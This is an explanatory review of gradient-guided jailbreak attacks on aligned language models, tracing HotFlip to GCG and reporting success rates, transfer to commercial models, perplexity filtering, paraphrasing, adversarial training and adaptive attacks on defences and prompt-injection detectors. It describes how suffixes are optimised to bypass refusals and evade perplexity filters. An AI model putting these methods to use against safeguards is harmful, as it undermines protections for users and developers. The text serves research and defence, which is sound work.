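On Llama-2, a single suffix made for 25 requests succeeded on 84% of new requests, while suffixes made for individual requests succeeded on only 56% of the requests they were made for. One possible reason is that a shared suffix can't depend on the details of a single request or target, so it has to exploit something more general about how the model decides whether to refuse.

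### No meaning to preserve

An attack on a classifier counts only if the correct answer stays the same, which ruled out most of HotFlip's word swaps. An attack on refusal has no such constraint, because developers intend the model to withhold harmful content however a user phrases the request. Any text that extracts that content exposes a failure, even a nonsense suffix. Zou and colleagues regard this as a more clear-cut threat model, which is a definition of what an attacker may do and what counts as success.

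The change moves the difficult judgement from the input to the output, because someone now has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply that contained the chosen toxic phrase, including one in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking. Zou and colleagues needed human judgement in some cases to decide whether a model had really tried to comply.

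Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who has no reason to hide the attack, from a third party who plants text in something an assistant will read, such as an email. The third party may face tighter limits on how the text can look.

### From HotFlip to GCG, and why it took so long

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as AutoPrompt with minor changes. In their account, HotFlip introduced the one-hot gradient and always made the swap with the best estimated effect. AutoPrompt improved on this by running the model on several candidate swaps, and ARCA by taking gradients at several possible tokens. Zou and colleagues suggest that a version of ARCA that considers all positions might work even better.

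This history leaves out the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues, which already included the exact check. Zou and colleagues cite that work as an example of attacks on text models and for its universal, transferable triggers, but don't mention it when they discuss search methods. Ben-Tov and Sharif include it in the line from HotFlip to GCG.

Zou and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons why nobody had already broken an aligned model this way, even though the method was close to existing ones. Researchers who attacked text models had concentrated on classifiers, where nonsense text proves little, and they may have kept this outlook. Language models had also only recently become capable enough for their harmful output to be worth extracting.

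Carlini and colleagues had attacked Vicuna a month earlier and mostly failed, so neglect can't be the whole explanation. They were trying to make the model produce particular toxic words after a harmless conversation, whereas Zou and colleagues tried to make it agree to a request already in the prompt. AutoPrompt's 95% success rate on Vicuna suggests that the choice of target mattered as much on that model as any improvement in the search.

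### How much the gradient contributes

GCG can succeed even if HotFlip's estimate is inaccurate in large models, because the exact checks can compensate for a poor shortlist. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, measured the accuracy directly. They optimised a one-token suffix and compared the estimated and true rankings of the 64 shortlisted tokens at intervals during the search. Over 640 comparisons, the agreement was 0.044, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

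This small test covered only tokens that the estimate had already ranked near the top. The estimate could order those tokens badly and still separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. The rank correlation of 0.61 for HotFlip's character flips in translation is a different statistic from a different kind of comparison, so the two figures don't show how much accuracy fell.

Part of the error comes from distance, since the slope at the current token's embedding may not hold as far as the new one. Ranking by dot product adds to the problem because it mixes the direction of a swap with its size, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO-Attack*. A distant token in roughly the right direction can outrank a nearby one in almost exactly the right direction. In the *Faster-GCG* test, a penalty on distant tokens raised the agreement to 0.285. The gradient itself can also be improved. In the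 2024 experiments on Llama-2, reducing the part that flows through some of the network's layers raised exact matches from 54% to 72%.

Interpretability research suggests that the estimate works best as a coarse filter. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) looked for text that strongly activates chosen internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, a better rank hardly made a token more likely to help, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Among tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones did improve the result more often. The estimate also tended to undervalue useful punctuation and formatting tokens.

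GCG can work with an approximate gradient. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear model to predict the gradient from a network's internal activations, which removes the backward pass during the attack. On one set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 50.9% of the time with predicted gradients and 49.4% with exact ones against Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% against Llama-2-7B. These differences were within the margin of error. The attack still used the true loss to choose every swap.

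That doesn't make the gradient unnecessary, since the predictor had learned from real gradients. Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes, which did much worse, but these involved no search, so the comparison can't separate the gradient's contribution from that of the exact checks.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this more directly. They compared 14 search methods on four open models, giving each the same amount of computation and ranking them by the lowest loss they reached. PAL, a variant of GCG that samples candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3. Replacing its gradient with random numbers worsened that rank to about 5. The gradient helped, but proposing candidates at random and computing their exact loss did almost as well as standard GCG, which had an average rank of 4.5.

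Plain HotFlip, which has no exact check, came last by a wide margin. The lack of a check also explains why replacing the gradient with random numbers had ruined HotFlip's beam search, which had no other information about which swaps would work.

Researchers still use HotFlip's rule when they want a simple method. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the rule to a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from copying that reasoning. The table compares HotFlip's rule with the four later searches.

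| Method | Goal | Where it takes the gradient | How it chooses positions | How it checks candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (2017) | Make a classifier mislabel one text | At the current tokens | By the estimate, together with the new token | No exact check; it relies on estimates |
| Universal triggers (2019) | Cause a chosen prediction on many inputs | At the current trigger tokens, averaged over a batch | In order, from left to right | Runs the model on each position's shortlist and keeps the best sequences in a beam |
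| AutoPrompt (2020) | Draw out correct answers | At the current trigger token, over a batch | One position per step, fixed in advance | Runs the model on that position's shortlist, using a different batch |
| ARCA (2023) | Find a prompt and output that show a chosen behaviour | At several random tokens in the position, averaged | One position at a time, in the prompt or output | Runs the model on that position's shortlist |
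| GCG (2023) | Make an aligned model begin to comply | At the current suffix tokens, summed over requests and models when there are several | All positions compete at every step | Runs the model on a random sample from all the shortlists |

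## How robust aligned models are to optimised prompts

GCG can make an open model comply with harmful requests if the attacker has the model's weights. This doesn't show that the same suffix works on a closed commercial model, or that an attack would get past a deployed product, where filters may check the model's input and output. The evidence for these three claims differs.

White-box success on open models is the best established of the three, but it is the least informative about practical danger. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that someone with the weights could train the refusals away and wouldn't need a suffix. White-box attacks are still useful as a demanding test of refusal training.

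### Counting successes on open models

Success rates depend heavily on how researchers judge the replies. Many studies count any reply without a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry" as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this test with a stricter one, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the reply was harmful. The table gives GCG's success rates on three open models.

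| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o judge | Coding requests, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not usable | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The phrase test was useless for GPT-OSS-20B because this model writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the stock phrases.

Tan and colleagues conclude that GCG works less well on larger models, but their experiment can't isolate the effect of size because the three models come from different developers, who trained them differently. The attack was also weak. It tested 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, less than a tenth as many in total as Zou and colleagues tested. A larger search might have found more successful suffixes for the 20-billion-parameter model.

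*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 18 attacks and 33 models, gives a better comparison because it includes models of several sizes from the same family. It found no correlation between size and robustness across six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness varied widely between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size. The benchmark uses a language model as its judge, which counts any clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the resulting code wouldn't run. This separates whether a model complies from how well it can do the task.

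HotFlip's estimate can also help measure robustness unrelated to refusals. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much changing a few tokens disrupts a model's predictions on ordinary text. At randomly chosen positions, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, ran the model on each, and kept the one that raised the loss the most. As a control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

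The guided swaps were more disruptive than random ones on all six models, which were small GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. On the smallest GPT-2, guided swaps of up to 5% of the tokens raised the loss from 3.92 to 5.38. Random swaps raised it to 4.81, about 60% of that increase. Part of the remaining gap may exist only because the chosen tokens were themselves hard to predict. But the guided swaps also changed the model's generated text more, with an edit distance from the original output of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for random swaps (on a scale from 0 to 1).

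The control doesn't separate the gradient's contribution from that of the exact checks, but another test by Chan and colleagues helps to. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, random swaps gave a loss of 8.52 and guided swaps 11.03. When they cut the shortlist to the single top-ranked token, the loss reached only 8.91. Most of the advantage over random swaps therefore came from trying several candidates, as in the earlier comparisons of search methods.

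### Transfer to commercial models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested whether three suffixes would work on models they were not optimised on. They optimised two on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to commercial models.

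| Model | Request alone | Best single suffix | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The ensemble consists of the three suffixes and a longer one that joins them, and it succeeds on a request if any of the four works. This is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it overstates how well any one suffix works. The PaLM 2 figures are even more favourable to the attack, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

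The paper's text and table give somewhat different attack success rates. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and another gives "up to 84%" for both. All of these figures are now historical, because they describe the March 2023 versions of both models. The researchers warned the companies before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working.

Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Earlier research on images had shown that attacks transfer well between a model and another trained to imitate it. If this explanation is right, the high success rate on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models. Zou and colleagues propose testing it by training imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on those models improve.

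A suffix optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs transferred better on average than the same study's other suffixes. This was a step towards testing whether attacks transfer because one model imitates another, but an average over several commercial models can't show whether the suffix worked especially well on Claude. Imitation also can't be the only cause of transfer, since the suffixes worked on PaLM 2, a Google model that Vicuna wasn't trained to imitate.

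More optimisation didn't always improve transfer. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The later steps were probably fitting the suffix to quirks of the open models. Joining the suffixes together raised success on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often responded with a request for clarification.

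Meade and colleagues, who found transfer between open models inconsistent, also found that models aligned by preference optimisation were extremely hard to attack, even with triggers optimised directly on them. Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. Models aligned by fine-tuning on examples of good replies were easier to attack. When a trigger fails to transfer, the cause may therefore be a robust target as well as a mismatch between models.

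Training on human preferences does not always make a model robust to optimised prompts. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way, yet a single suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised with GCG succeeded on 84% of new requests to it. On *HarmBench*, which uses different requests and a different judge, GCG's success rate on the same model was 31.8%.

The attacks' low success rate against Claude 2, 2.1%, may also be partly due to a filter outside the model. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website often returned no answer at all, apparently because a filter had blocked the request before it reached the model.

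### Filtering and rewriting prompts

Zou and colleagues expected such filters to fail, because attackers on image classifiers had always managed to fool the classifier and the detector together. Jain and colleagues tested whether this also holds for text. They started with a perplexity filter, which exploits the fact that GCG's suffixes usually look like gibberish. A language model computes how improbable each token is after the preceding ones, and the filter averages the result over the n tokens in the prompt:

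log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose average perplexity is above a chosen threshold. A stricter version also checks each stretch of ten tokens, so that a long, ordinary request can't hide a short suffix by lowering the average. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every AdvBench request that has no suffix.

At most 1% of standard GCG prompts passed either filter on any of five open models. But the whole-prompt filter also blocked about 6% of harmless instructions, and the stricter filter blocked about 9%. When Guanaco was used to compute the probabilities, the stricter filter blocked 16%. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a filter that simply rejects prompts. They suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks, or to help identify malicious users.

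An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that also reads more naturally, by minimising

(1 − α) × target loss + α × log perplexity

The weight α controls how much naturalness counts. GCG handled this combined goal poorly. At α = 0.1, its suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one, and higher weights made the attack ineffective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate with no filter in place from 32% to 52% of requests, and 32% of the shorter suffixes passed the stricter filter.

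Jain and colleagues were surprised that a defence as simple as a perplexity filter held up so well, since image optimisers easily satisfy two goals at once. They attribute the difference to the weakness of existing text optimisers and leave open whether better ones will appear. The filter works poorly against attacks written in fluent English, which lack the improbable tokens it detects.

Another defence has a second language model paraphrase each prompt, which usually removes the suffix. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates without an attack. But the quality of answers to harmless instructions fell by roughly 10%. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can target it directly. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a prompt that made a Llama-2 paraphraser reproduce ten adversarial tokens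 exactly.

### Training a model against GCG

Adversarial training against HotFlip lowered that attack's success rate only from 98% to 69%. The same approach takes much more computation with GCG, because a single attack on a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues trained on human-written harmful prompts paired with refusals. This made almost no difference, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

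The researchers behind *HarmBench* found a cheaper way to train on GCG's own attacks. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model changes. At each training step, it takes eight prompts from the pool, runs five steps of GCG on them, and updates the model to lower two losses:

away loss = −log(1 − p(target reply | attack prompt))

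toward loss = −log p(refusal | attack prompt)

One loss makes the compliant reply less likely, and a second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third, on ordinary conversations, helps keep the model useful. Every 50 steps, the method restarts a fifth of the pool of attacks to keep them varied.

Training took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running GCG from scratch for all 4,000 attack prompts (eight at each of 500 steps) would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself.

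GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The training also made the model somewhat worse at conversation and general knowledge. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, which tests both, while a comparable model without this training scored 6.5.

The training improved robustness to every attack in the benchmark, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those where another language model writes the prompts. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) defeated this model with a search that uses no gradients, so hiding gradients from an attacker is not enough to protect a model.

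### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The R2D2 result illustrates a wider problem with how researchers test defences. Many use a fixed list of known attack prompts, or run GCG unchanged with little computation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works, adapt to it and have ample computing power. They tested 12 published defences this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

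Most of the automated attacks used a language model to propose prompts, scored the results and fed the scores back to produce better prompts. In some experiments, the attacking model was also trained on its scores. Successful attacks were checked by hand, because automated judges can be fooled. The trained attacker defeated Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model on adversarial examples to resist harmful requests, on every request.

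The tests of outside classifiers used prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in text that an assistant reads. Four detectors screened this text. The automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless messages, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

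These tests favour the attacker because the search had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a real product would usually not have. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but found that combining several didn't solve the problem. The results don't directly measure how well filters for harmful requests or replies work, since the detectors had a different task.

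People were collectively even more effective than the automated search. More than 500 competed to defeat the defences, and on a subset of tasks where both could be compared, together they succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. Because this result combines many people's attempts, it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the search.

Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on text "unreliable" and "brittle", and recommend methods that work directly with text. Their experiments provide little evidence for this ranking. They ran GCG against only one defence, an optimised protective prompt called RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for the trained attacker.

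One explanation for the brittleness is the step that converts optimised embeddings back into tokens. This fits methods such as PEZ better than it fits GCG, which tests valid tokens throughout.

Gradient-based attacks may also become more reliable. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents have designed attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones, so a defence that withstands GCG may fail against its successors. The most recent commercial system in these tests is Model Armor protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, from October 2025. The results show that defences of that period could fail against determined attackers, but not how often attacks succeed against products deployed in late 2026.
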